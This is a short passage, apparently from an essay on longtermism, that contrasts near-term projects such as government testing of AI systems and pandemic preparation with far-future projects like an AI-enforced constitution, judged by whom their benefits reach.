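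Some projects that longtermists recommend therefore require no predictions beyond the next few decades. A government can test AI systems for dangerous faults, or prepare for pandemics, because a disaster might kill its own citizens. It needs to know whether the project lowers that risk at a reasonable cost, and it can partly check this within a few years. Supporters of other longtermist projects, such as writing a constitution that AI will enforce for thousands of years or improving humanity's values in the distant future, have to justify the spending mainly by its effects on people who don't yet exist.
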